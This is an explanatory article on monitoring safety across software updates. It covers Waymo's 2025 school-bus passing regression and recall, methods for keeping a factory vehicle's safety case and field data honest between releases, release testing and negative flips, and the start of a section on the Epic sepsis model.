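In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to pick up or drop off children. When a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm (a sign that swings out from the side of the bus), Texas law requires drivers to stop and wait until the bus moves on. None of the passes caused a collision, so they do not appear in the crash record that makes Waymo look much safer than human drivers. Waymo had to explain the behaviour to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, and named a software release in its explanation.

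### The release that introduced the fault

Waymo traced the fault to its driverless software release of 20 August 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car on.

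According to Waymo, this was a regression caused by a new component interacting with an old one. Such faults are easy to miss in testing. The new predictions could have scored better than the old ones when tested alone, because the danger arose only when an unchanged feature acted on them.

Waymo's account does not explain every pass. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) counted 19 violations from the start of the school year to 14 November, so at least seven have no public explanation. Some of the videos described in NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* also fit Waymo's account poorly. The fault concerned cars that were already stopping or had stopped, but in these videos the car drove past the first of the bus's two stop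 arms and then halted abruptly beside the bus.

School began in Austin on 19 August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, so the cars would have met far more stopped buses in September than in July, whatever software they ran. Waymo's filing gives no rate for earlier releases. The documents therefore support the claim that the August release introduced one way of passing buses illegally, but they don't show that earlier releases handled buses well.

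### Incidents before and after the fix

The table combines Waymo's release dates with known incidents, mostly from Austin, where every school bus has cameras that record passing vehicles.

| Dates | Software on the road | Known incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to mid-September 2025 | The 20 August release starts to reach the fleet | Austin's count begins; Waymo links no incident in these weeks to the fault |
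| Mid-September to 4 November | The 20 August release is in broad use | An Atlanta pass and the first event Waymo links to the fault, both on 22 September; about 14 violations in Austin since 19 August |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo rolls out a fix, so old and new software are both in use | 5 more violations in Austin, the last on 14 November |
| 18 November to mid-January 2026 | All affected cars have the fix | 5 more in Austin, including 1 December and 12 January |
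| Mid-January to the end of March | The fix and any later changes | 1 more ticket in Austin by 9 March; another incident on 25 March |

Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), cites the five violations after 5 November as proof that the update was not working. They are weak evidence because Waymo was still installing the fix, and those cars may have had the old software. The next five are much stronger evidence because the whole affected fleet had the new software by then. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the district's total at 24 by mid-January.

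The violation rate in Austin did eventually fall. It was about 1.5 a week until mid-November, and there were five violations in the next eight weeks. If three of those weeks were school holidays, the old rate would have produced seven or eight, and five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. But from mid-January to late March there were only about two publicly known incidents, when the old rate would have produced about 15. Chance cannot plausibly explain that drop if the cars kept meeting as many buses. It is unclear from these figures whether the November fix or a later change by Waymo caused the drop.

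In November 2026, NHTSA announced that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This fits the Austin figures only if NHTSA counted many incidents outside Austin or left out most of Austin's early tickets. Outsiders cannot check this because the totals are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

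Even if a clear majority of the incidents happened after the fix, that would not mean the rate had risen. The fix had been in service for much longer than the faulty release, and if the fleet grew during 2026, it would have encountered more buses.

### Who noticed first

The earliest known record of this behaviour comes from Waymo's field monitoring, which on 22 September identified a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo only later recognised this as the first event of its kind.

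Also on 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a school bus while children were getting off. A local television station broadcast video of the incident that month, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October because of a media report, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists that one incident and no reports from the manufacturer. The federal crash-reporting order did not require Waymo to report the incident, because it does not cover traffic violations without a crash.

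The Atlanta case also led Austin ISD to review its own footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars. By 29 October, the district had found 12 violations and written to the company. Waymo decided to deploy a fix the next day, but its engineers had already been analysing a rise in such events. Since Waymo dates that analysis only to "October", it is unclear whether the company or outsiders recognised the pattern first.

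Waymo could also have learned of the violations from the tickets it received by post. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the company must have known about them because it paid each ticket on time. But a company can pay a ticket without any of its engineers hearing of it. A maker that wants to use citations as safety data has to send each one, along with the software version, to the people who monitor releases.

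The number of known incidents also depends heavily on how they are detected. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports come from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone witnessing a violation. A city may therefore have no reports simply because its buses have no cameras.

### An indicator for stopped school buses

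An indicator for this behaviour should measure illegal passes per encounter with a stopped school bus. The invented figures below show why a fleet-wide average would miss the problem. They are for a fleet that drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in October 2025.

| Four school weeks | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 8 million | 8 million |
| All traffic violations | 1,600 | 1,520 |
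| Violations per million miles | 200 | 190 |
| Encounters with stopped school buses | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Illegal passes | 2 | 20 |
| Illegal passes per 10,000 encounters | 1 | 10 |

The new release commits 5% fewer violations overall but passes stopped school buses ten times as often. Even without the other improvements, the 18 extra school bus violations would not stand out in the total, because a count of 1,600 typically varies by about 40 through chance alone.

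Counting passes separately would reveal the change quickly. With 5,000 encounters a week, the old release averages half a pass a week and the new one averages five. If the maker sets an alarm at three passes in a week, the new release has an 88% chance of triggering it in its first full week. The old release would trigger it about once in 70 weeks. Waymo took about six weeks from broad deployment to deciding to deploy a fix. However, its real rates are not public, and a smaller increase would take longer to detect.

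Miles are a poor measure of exposure here because few school buses run in summer. Suppose the fleet drives another 8 million miles in July but meets only 200 stopped buses. The new release would then average 0.2 passes in the month and look excellent per mile. In September the rate per mile would jump, although the software had not changed. A maker that monitored a release only in July would learn almost nothing about how it behaves around school buses, and should wait for enough encounters before concluding that it is safe around them.

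In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for this denominator, the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked for the exact software version in each incident and how Waymo first learned of the incident. Together, these data would allow a comparison between releases, which the public figures don't allow.

Encounters with stopped school buses are hard to count because, as with pedestrians, the car does not log a bus it fails to detect. Waymo could search its recordings afterwards with a slower, more accurate model, or compare its cars' positions with those of the buses. School district cameras provide a further check because they do not depend on the car's perception.

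### How a validated fix can fail on the road

Waymo's fix stopped the software from prioritising getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus, and included other improvements around school buses. Waymo validated the software successfully before installing it, but a fix can work as intended and still leave other causes of the same behaviour.

One such cause appeared on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus, then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the preliminary report on the incident by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

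Tests of the driving software alone would not have caught this mistake, because a person outside the car made it. An indicator that counts every illegal pass would include it. A second indicator, the share of remote assistants' answers that are wrong, would help find the cause.

Tests also cover too few situations. In early December, Austin ISD let Waymo use seven buses and the district's parking lots for testing. Waymo brought two cars for about four hours. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed.

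Suppose such a test included 200 encounters and no illegal passes. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 75 illegal passes a week for the hypothetical fleet. A parking lot also lacks most of the traffic whose movements the software must predict. Replaying recordings of real encounters would add that traffic, but would cover only situations the fleet has already met.

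The maker therefore has to keep measuring after the fix. Even with no illegal passes, the invented fleet would need 30,000 encounters, or six school weeks, to show with 95% confidence that the rate was back to 1 in 10,000 or lower. Less than three weeks after it finished installing its fix, Waymo said it believed that its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

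### Waymo's defence and its critics

Waymo stresses that no collision resulted and that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. It told NewsNation's local affiliate that in the Austin incidents the cars proceeded cautiously with nobody in their path. But Austin ISD says that in one incident a car drove on moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

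Human drivers are a low standard here. School Bus Fleet cites a 2025 survey that estimated about 39.3 million illegal passes in a year. Austin's school district mailed more than 6,700 citations starting in August 2025, and Waymo's 19 violations amount to roughly one for every 350 of them. Whether Waymo did better than human drivers depends on its share of the driving around school buses. If its cars drove one in every 350 of those miles, they were about average. Koopman's rough estimate that they were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers implies a share of about one mile in 3,500.

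Comparing averages also leaves out what happens after a ticket. Koopman cites a reoffending rate of only 2% among drivers caught by Austin's cameras. When a Waymo car gets a ticket, every car with the same release can still make the same mistake until engineers change the software. "The Waymos were not learning," Pickford complained. But a working fix reaches every car within days.

Koopman also argues that if the failures were new, Waymo's earlier miles were weak evidence of how the cars would behave around school buses, because the cars had driven those miles on different software. Waymo's own explanation supports this. Its cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that introduced the fault.

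The sharpest dispute was over whether Waymo should keep driving while it fixed the fault. In November, Austin ISD demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee compliance. Waymo refused. A shutdown would have moved some passengers to cars with human drivers, who crash more often and also pass stopped school buses. But Koopman lists narrower options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking data to avoid the buses. In 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes of mistakes around construction zones, according to a later recall report filed with NHTSA. A similar restriction around school buses seems reasonable for the weeks when Waymo knew of the fault but had not finished fixing it.

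### How a software recall works

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and provide a remedy. This counts as a recall even if no vehicle goes to a workshop. In a software recall, the defective part can be a range of releases. Waymo's recall covered the driverless software from the 20 August release up to, but not including, the 5 November release, on 3,067 vehicles.

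Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, 23 days after the last affected car had received the fix. It owned all the cars, so it had no customers to notify or repairs to schedule, and the filing did not change how the cars drove. The recall's remedy was the November software update, although Austin ISD listed the update and the recall as separate attempts to solve the problem, and Koopman wrote that Waymo seemed to have two failed fixes.

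A recall still matters because it puts the defect, its cause and the affected releases on public record. On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). NHTSA can later investigate whether the remedy was adequate and demand a new or wider recall.

The date of a recall is a poor guide to when the danger began or ended. The software that Waymo recalled in May 2025, on 1,212 vehicles, was older than a release from the previous November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). When Waymo recalled cars in 2026 because they might drive into floodwater, it did not yet have a final remedy. In the meantime, it restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps, and NHTSA required an amended report describing the eventual remedy.

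On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original school bus investigation and opened a "recall query" covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not yet reached a conclusion. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, a period that includes the summer holidays.

The NTSB is also still investigating. It added the 25 March incident to its inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, and plans to issue non-binding safety recommendations. Koopman expected the full report to take 12 to 24 months from the investigation's start in January 2026.

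Waymo has recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over two other faults, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The cars entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. About a year earlier, Austin police had told Waymo at monthly meetings that its cars were disregarding officers' directions.

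## A factory vehicle that brakes for people: from field data to a release decision

Outsiders could not work out which Waymo release handled school buses worst, because the counts they needed are confidential. A maker can get those counts for its own vehicles by collecting the right data, and it must then use them to decide on the next release. These steps are easier to follow for a factory vehicle, which moves slowly, works in a small area and meets the same people every day.

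In their short paper *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), from Fraunhofer's Institute for Cognitive Systems and Siemens, use the example of an automated guided vehicle, a driverless cart that moves goods around a factory. The vehicle makes an emergency stop when a learned detector finds something in its way in the camera images. They start from the fact that factories differ in corridor width, vehicle speed and onboard computing power. A safety case that is valid in one factory may therefore be wrong in another, even with identical software.

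### Evidence that software can check

Evidence in a safety case usually consists of documents, and after a change an engineer has to reread them to find out which still apply. Cheng and colleagues turn each piece of evidence into a number or a logical formula, so software can check whether it still holds.

Their example concerns false alarms. The safety case claims that stopping for an obstacle that isn't there costs time but endangers nobody. That is only true if whatever follows the vehicle can stop too. Slightly rewritten, the formula is

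$$d(t)\ge b\;\wedge\;FP(t)\;\wedge\;near(t)\;\rightarrow\;\forall t'\in[t,\,t+T]:\ d(t')>0$$

Here *d* is the distance to the follower, *b* is the longest braking distance the follower may need, and *T* is the longest time the vehicle takes to stop. *FP* means that the detector reports an obstacle that does not exist, and *near* means that the combined sensor data also show something close ahead. In words, if the follower keeps its distance, a false alarm does not lead to a collision from behind. (The formula only covers the time until the vehicle has stopped. A full version would have to continue until the follower has stopped as well.)

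Each term carries tags, such as "rear-agent" and "braking distance". Suppose the factory's rules require a gap of 2.5 metres, and it buys heavier tow tractors that need 3.5 metres to stop instead of 2. An engineer searches the safety case for those tags, finds the formula and enters the new value. The assumption no longer holds because the stopping distance now exceeds the gap, so false alarms have become dangerous even though the detector hasn't changed.

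Simple physics can show how some changes affect the argument. At 1.5 metres per second, a vehicle that takes ten images a second travels 15 centimetres between images. Doubling the frame rate halves that distance, so the vehicle stops sooner and the argument still holds. But in practice, the extra images might overload the computer. Cheng and colleagues suggest repeating some of the original tests after a change, because the argument may have gaps.

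If all the evidence remains valid, engineers update the stored values and close the task. If some of it fails, they try to repair it, for example by collecting more data. Some changes need a new argument, which people probably have to write by hand. For example, replacing a detector that draws boxes around objects with one that assigns every pixel to a category changes what the safety case must cover, because the two fail in different ways.

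Cheng and colleagues built a prototype that displays the safety case as a tree and marks invalid evidence in red. It uses a database that engineers can search by tag and that is linked to a tool for testing neural networks. They reported no factory trial and did not measure how often a search misses evidence that a change has affected. This gap is important because a search finds only evidence that someone has given the relevant tag. If nobody tagged the detection tests with "floor", a search for that tag after the factory lays a shiny new floor would miss them.

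This is early work, which its authors consider best suited to prototyping. Limited testing is common in the field. Of the 136 publications on monitoring that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, about 53% included tests in laboratory experiments, simulations or academic case studies, and 24% proposed a solution without evaluating it. Only 13% included an evaluation in industry.

Later research has developed several parts of the idea. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) lists methods that use trained models, language processing or links between the design and the argument to find the affected parts of a safety case. At least one of these methods still needs people to discard false matches. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), each piece of evidence has an estimate of the effort needed to produce it again. After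 a change, software can rerun the checks that take little effort while people review the highest-stakes claims. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes work that lets monitoring data trigger a new safety evaluation.

The hardest question is which evidence remains valid after an update. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), if a new component provides the same guarantees to the rest of the system as the old one, rechecking that component may be enough. If the update changes how the components divide the work, several other claims may no longer hold. Researchers have not yet developed general rules for telling these cases apart.

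### Recording what happened

Cheng and colleagues name near-collisions and unfamiliar images as reasons to recheck a safety case, but do not describe how to collect data on them. Suppose a maker has 40 such vehicles in service, each with a camera and a laser scanner, and wants to know what share of the people in the vehicles' path the camera misses.

The vehicles cannot record everything, so something has to trigger a recording. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle et al., 2026) distinguishes triggers based on rules, meaning and errors. For the factory vehicle, these could be hard braking, an image that contains both a forklift and a person, and a disagreement between two components. Hard braking is a poor trigger by itself, because the vehicle brakes when the detector finds someone. If the detector misses a person, the vehicle makes no recording, so the miss rate looks close to zero.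 The maker therefore also needs triggers that do not depend on the camera, such as a detection by the laser scanner, contact with the bumper, or a worker pressing the emergency stop.

It also needs a random sample of ordinary driving, to catch misses that trigger no upload. Suppose the vehicles meet 10,000 people in a month, brake for 9,900 and miss 100. They upload every braking event and 1% of everything else, so the data contain about one of the 100 misses. Ignoring the different sampling rates would give a miss rate of 0.01% instead of 1%. Counting each sampled miss as 100 corrects this, but with only one sampled miss, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to more than 500. A larger sample from places where many people walk would narrow that range.

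Every record needs a stamp that identifies the release, the trained model, the sensors and the configuration, including settings such as the speed limit. UL 4600 requires this kind of link, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also calls for evidence with a timestamp and an automatic link to earlier versions. The vehicle should create the stamp from the software it is running. If a server creates it from a list of updates sent, failed updates can make a bad release look better than it is. Suppose the old release misses 1% of people and the new one 3%, but a third of the vehicles never installed the new one. The miss rate recorded for the new release would be only 2.3%.

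The stamp should include any on-board monitor that checks the detector. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) warn in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* that a monitor's test results apply only to the model and environment used in the test. The monitor therefore needs to be evaluated again when the detector changes, even if the monitor stays the same.

Clocks need checking because many indicators measure the time between two events. If the camera's clock runs 0.2 seconds ahead of the brake controller's, the vehicle appears to react 0.2 seconds faster than it does. At 1.5 metres per second, that understates the stopping distance by 30 centimetres. Sensor faults can also make the vehicle look safer than it is. A camera with a dirty lens detects fewer people, so the vehicle brakes less often and appears to have encountered fewer people. To detect this, the maker could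 put a test pattern at the charging station and have each vehicle photograph it whenever it docks.

Storage limits can hide an increase in hard braking. When an event recorder is full, it usually stops recording, although some recorders overwrite the oldest data, according to *Smart Black Box 2.0* (2021). Suppose a recorder has room for 50 events per shift. If the vehicle brakes hard 45 times in a shift under the old release and 80 times under the new one, the recorder keeps only 50 of the 80 events, and the increase looks like 11% instead of 78%. A simple counter that keeps running when the memory is full would avoid this.

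The recordings also show employees at work, so the maker has to limit who sees them and how long it keeps them. Deleting them can bias the results. If the maker deletes images after 30 days and unclear cases take longest to review, the lost cases will mostly be those in which the camera performed badly. The maker can review unclear cases first and report how many it deleted before resolving them.

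### Labelling and counting

Someone then has to establish which people were actually in each image. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this by relabelling four standard image collections, with at least 11 people judging each object. The number of labelled objects rose by 60% in KITTI, a collection of street scenes, and by 40% in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Missing labels were the main error in all four collections, and wrong categories were rare.

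Most of the missing objects were small, partly hidden or crowded together, and some were in areas that the original labellers had left out on purpose. Among large, clearly identifiable objects in KITTI, 2.4% of labels were missing. For a factory vehicle, a distant person matters less than a person two metres away, but someone half hidden behind a shelf may be about to step out.

If a person in an image is unlabelled, a detector that misses them can be scored as correct. This is especially likely if labellers start from the detector's own boxes and only confirm or correct them. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) notes that checking an existing box is much easier than searching a whole image for someone without one. Penquitt and colleagues also found that people tend to accept a suggested category in some collections. Labellers should therefore see at least part of the sample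 without any suggestions. In the studies Naveed and colleagues reviewed, methods that rely on expert labels assume the experts are always right.

Better labels changed the detectors' scores considerably but mostly didn't change their ranking. This is reassuring for a maker comparing two releases on the same images, but less so when the comparison depends on a few dozen scenes, because a handful of wrong labels could then determine the result.

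When the labels are ready, the maker calculates the miss rate for each kind of situation. *CUBICS*, from the same Fraunhofer institute as the factory vehicle, calculates such rates for a detector that missed 35% of 24,650 people in a set of road images. The detector missed 35% of people in clear daylight, 42% on rainy nights, and 17 out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The last rate comes from very little data, so the method assigns it a high uncertainty, which is a reason for the maker to collect more foggy images or keep the vehicle out of fog.

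This only works if the records describe the situation correctly. Suppose a faulty weather tag moves 22 detected people from clear daylight into the foggy group. They are only 0.5% of the daylight data, but the detection rate in "fog" would rise from 23% to about 44%. If the tag is uncertain, *CUBICS* divides each observation between the possible situations. With an 80% chance of rain, for example, a miss would count as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 in dry weather.

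Leaving out difficult images has a similar effect. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a monitor that rejects images in which a detector has probably missed a person. The detector found 64.3% of people in all images, but 84.5% in those the monitor accepted. Such a monitor could be useful in a vehicle that slows down after each rejection, and the rejected images are good candidates for upload. But the monitor does not improve the detector, and a maker that calculated the miss rate from accepted images alone would get 15.5% instead of 35.7%.

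### Who acts on an alert

When the miss rate crosses its threshold, the alert has to reach someone with the authority to act. The factory and the vehicles' maker share this responsibility. A shift supervisor can slow or stop the vehicles at once, but only the maker can repair the software. The factory also knows first about new shelves, lighting or shift patterns, and the maker may spend days looking for a software fault if nobody reports these changes. A sensible rule would send the alert to one named person at each organisation and slow the vehicles automatically if neither responds within a set time.

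People can also make the indicator look better while handling the alert. An engineer may trace a miss to a dirty lens, close the case as "not a software fault" and remove it from the count. The worker in front of the vehicle was in just as much danger, so the event should stay in the miss rate, with the cause recorded separately. Engineers may also be tempted to raise the threshold because there are too many alerts. Of the 136 studies, Naveed and colleagues list only one that aimed to prevent alert fatigue, and setting thresholds by hand was one of the main burdens on engineers.

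### Three ways to test a new release

#### Replaying recorded scenes

The simplest replay feeds the same recorded images to the old and new releases and compares what they detect. This is inexpensive and endangers nobody, but it does not show whether the vehicle would have stopped in time. To find out, engineers can rebuild the scene in a simulator and let the new release drive while everyone else follows their recorded path. *DriveE2E* (2025), a road-traffic simulator of this kind, lists the lack of reactions from other road users as its limitation.

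Suppose that in the recording, the vehicle ran the old release and kept driving while a tow tractor followed at a steady speed. In the replay, the new release brakes and the tractor, still moving at its recorded speed, hits the vehicle, although a real driver would probably have braked. *AETHER* (2026) found that replay systematically attributes collisions to the driving software when the simulation itself produces them.

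Replay can also make a release look safer than it is, which is more dangerous. For example, a worker in the recording may have stepped back because the old release was still approaching quickly. The new release slows down earlier and more gently, but the worker in the replay steps back anyway, so the scene counts as a success. A real worker who saw the vehicle slow down might have kept walking into its path. The recording shows only how people reacted to the old release. Over months, workers might also learn that the vehicle always stops and start stepping in front of it more often.

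*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) lists two more reasons why tests on recordings predict interactive driving poorly: small errors add up over time, and the vehicle ends up in situations that the recording does not contain. The paper also cites Waymo research in which errors on recordings predicted failures in interactive simulation, but only among models with the same basic design. A maker can therefore trust a replay more after retraining a detector than after replacing it with a different kind of model.

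*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends combining tests on recordings with simulations in which other road users react. *AETHER* simulates pedestrians and riders who respond to the vehicle. Simulated people can behave unrealistically, so the result depends on how well they are modelled.

#### Running the new release silently

In silent running, or "shadow mode", the new release receives live sensor data on a working vehicle but does not control it. Tesla was the first company to explicitly propose using this method to select data from mass-produced cars, according to *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023). On the factory vehicle, shadow mode would test the new release in conditions missing from the recordings, such as this week's shelves and lighting. Whenever the new release and the one controlling the vehicle produce different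 results for a person, the vehicle can upload the scene for labelling.

But the old release still drives, so people react only to its behaviour. The new release also never has to recover from a situation that its own decisions created. If both releases miss the same person, they don't disagree, so nothing is uploaded. The maker therefore still needs the laser scanner and the random sample. Running two models at once can also slow the computer, so engineers must check that the silent one does not delay the brakes.

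#### Releasing to a few vehicles first

The maker can learn how people respond to a new release only by letting it control vehicles. It could install the release on five of the 40 vehicles, compare them with the others for a few weeks and keep the old release ready for a rollback.

Five vehicles meet few people, though. If together they meet 300 people a week at night, and the miss rate doubles from 1% to 2%, they would miss about six people a week instead of three. Chance can easily produce that difference, as it can with Waymo's crashes. A maker will also be tempted to start with a friendly customer whose clean floors, good lighting and well-trained staff would make almost any release look good. Choosing vehicles at random within each factory is fairer, but workers who meet both releases in the same corridor may still respond differently from workers who meet only one. A staged release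 should come last because, unlike the other two methods, it exposes people to faults that nobody has found yet.

### The same 10,000 scenes, twice

Suppose the maker replays 10,000 recorded scenes with both releases. A release fails a scene if it does not detect a person in time for the vehicle to stop. The old release fails 200 scenes and the new one fails 180.

| | New release passes | New release fails |
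|---|---|---|
| Old release passes | 9,730 | 70 |
| Old release fails | 90 | 110 |

The new release fixed 90 scenes and broke 70. The other 9,840 had the same result with both releases, so they don't help determine which release is better. McNemar's test, which is for paired results, therefore uses only the 160 scenes that changed. If the releases were equally good overall, each changed scene would be as likely to be fixed as broken, and a split at least as uneven as 90 to 70, in either direction, would occur about 13% of the time. This is weak evidence of an improvement, and it would be weaker still if the maker treated the results as two separate sets of scenes, since a difference this large would then occur by chance about 30% of the time.

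The picture changes when the maker looks at pedestrians at night. In that group the new release fixed 5 scenes and broke 20. The probability that chance alone would break 20 or more of the 25 is

$$P(X\ge 20)=\sum_{k=20}^{25}\binom{25}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{25}\approx 0.002$$

or about 0.2%. In all other scenes, the new release fixed 85 and broke 50, and chance would produce a result that good only about 0.2% of the time as well. So the unimpressive total hides two clear changes in opposite directions. The new release is better at most things and worse at detecting people in the dark.

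If the maker checked 20 kinds of situation and picked out the worst, the probability of finding a result this bad by chance would be about 4%, not 0.2%. The test also assumes that the scenes are independent. If 15 of the 20 broken scenes come from one corridor on one evening, they are closer to a single failure than to 15. Nor does the test measure the size of the problem. The net increase of 15 failures at night would raise the failure rate by five percentage points among 300 night scenes, but by only half a point among 3,000.

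### Why updates break cases that used to work

The 70 newly broken scenes are negative flips, which Yan and colleagues studied in image classifiers. Their share of all scenes, 0.7%, is called the negative flip rate. If the two releases failed independently, the new one would have broken about 176 scenes. It broke fewer because some scenes are hard for both.

Flips occur because many models can reach the same low average error, and ordinary training does not keep a new model close to the old one. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* points out that even answers the old model gave with high confidence can flip. A maker therefore cannot limit its replay to scenes that were difficult for the old release.

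Giving extra weight in training to cases the old model got right does not reliably reduce flips. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the flip rate from 6.4% to 5.7% on one collection of images but raised it from 7.8% to 11.1% on another. Penalising the new model for departing from the old one worked much better. Averaging the answers of many models reduced flips further, to 1.7% on the first collection, but required about 16 times as many parameters, which a small vehicle's computer may not be able to handle.

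Adding new data does not solve the problem by itself. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found that retraining the original pretrained model on the old and new data together leads to many negative flips. It proposes blending the parameters of the old and new models instead. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes work by other researchers that sets a maximum flip rate as a condition of training. A limit on the overall rate would not be enough for the factory vehicle, because cutting the broken scenes from 70 to 35 could still leave all 20 of those at night.

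Another option is to keep the old model and use it for some cases. Sheng and Lu tried this with language models by sending the older version the 10% of requests that seemed most likely to flip. Only one of the three examples they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. Gains were limited because the older version also got some answers wrong that the newer one had right.

A simpler option is to run both releases and brake if either detects a person. In the replay, the vehicle would then fail only the 110 scenes that both releases fail, instead of 180. This would take more computing and cause more unnecessary stops, because the vehicle would stop for false alarms from either release. Guerin and colleagues propose measuring such trade-offs with three numbers. If every failed scene counts equally, the safety gain is 70 scenes, the remaining hazard is 110, and the availability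 cost is the work lost to extra stops. Extra stops can also be dangerous, so the formula about the tow tractor applies again. Before choosing this option, the maker would have to check that drivers behind the vehicle keep enough distance.

On these results, the maker should not use the new release at night. It could use the release on day shifts only, provided that the vehicles reliably switch back to the old one and that dark corners of the hall count as night. Engineers should examine the 20 broken scenes one by one, since some may have wrong labels or a common cause such as a reflective floor. If they retrain the detector on those scenes, they need new night recordings for the next replay, because a detector can learn to pass 20 familiar scenes without getting better at finding people in the dark.

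## Sepsis alerts and the FDA's rules for updating medical AI

Checking a hospital warning system is harder than checking the factory vehicle, where someone labeling the images can usually tell whether a person stood in its path. The hospital may not know for days whether a patient becomes ill, and the warning itself can change the outcome. The best-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool from the medical-records software company Epic Systems that is used in hundreds of American hospitals. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and treatment works best when it starts early. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert.

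### The first version

Epic released the model in 2018. The first well-known independent test was *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). It covered about 38,500 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model's area under the curve (AUC), a measure on which 0.5 is no better than guessing, was 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

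At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis even though it flagged nearly one in five of all patients. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one case. The alerts also added little to what clinicians already knew, because only 7% of the patients with sepsis (183) had an alert and had not received antibiotics in time.

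Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from how each side defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so its correct predictions could include sepsis that a doctor already suspected. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study in which the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when only scores from before treatment began were counted.

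Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the Michigan study. Data from other hospitals mostly support the study. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65, although results differed greatly between hospitals.

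### A control chart for alerts

In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, then counted alerts across four health systems before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case, with at most one alert per patient per day.

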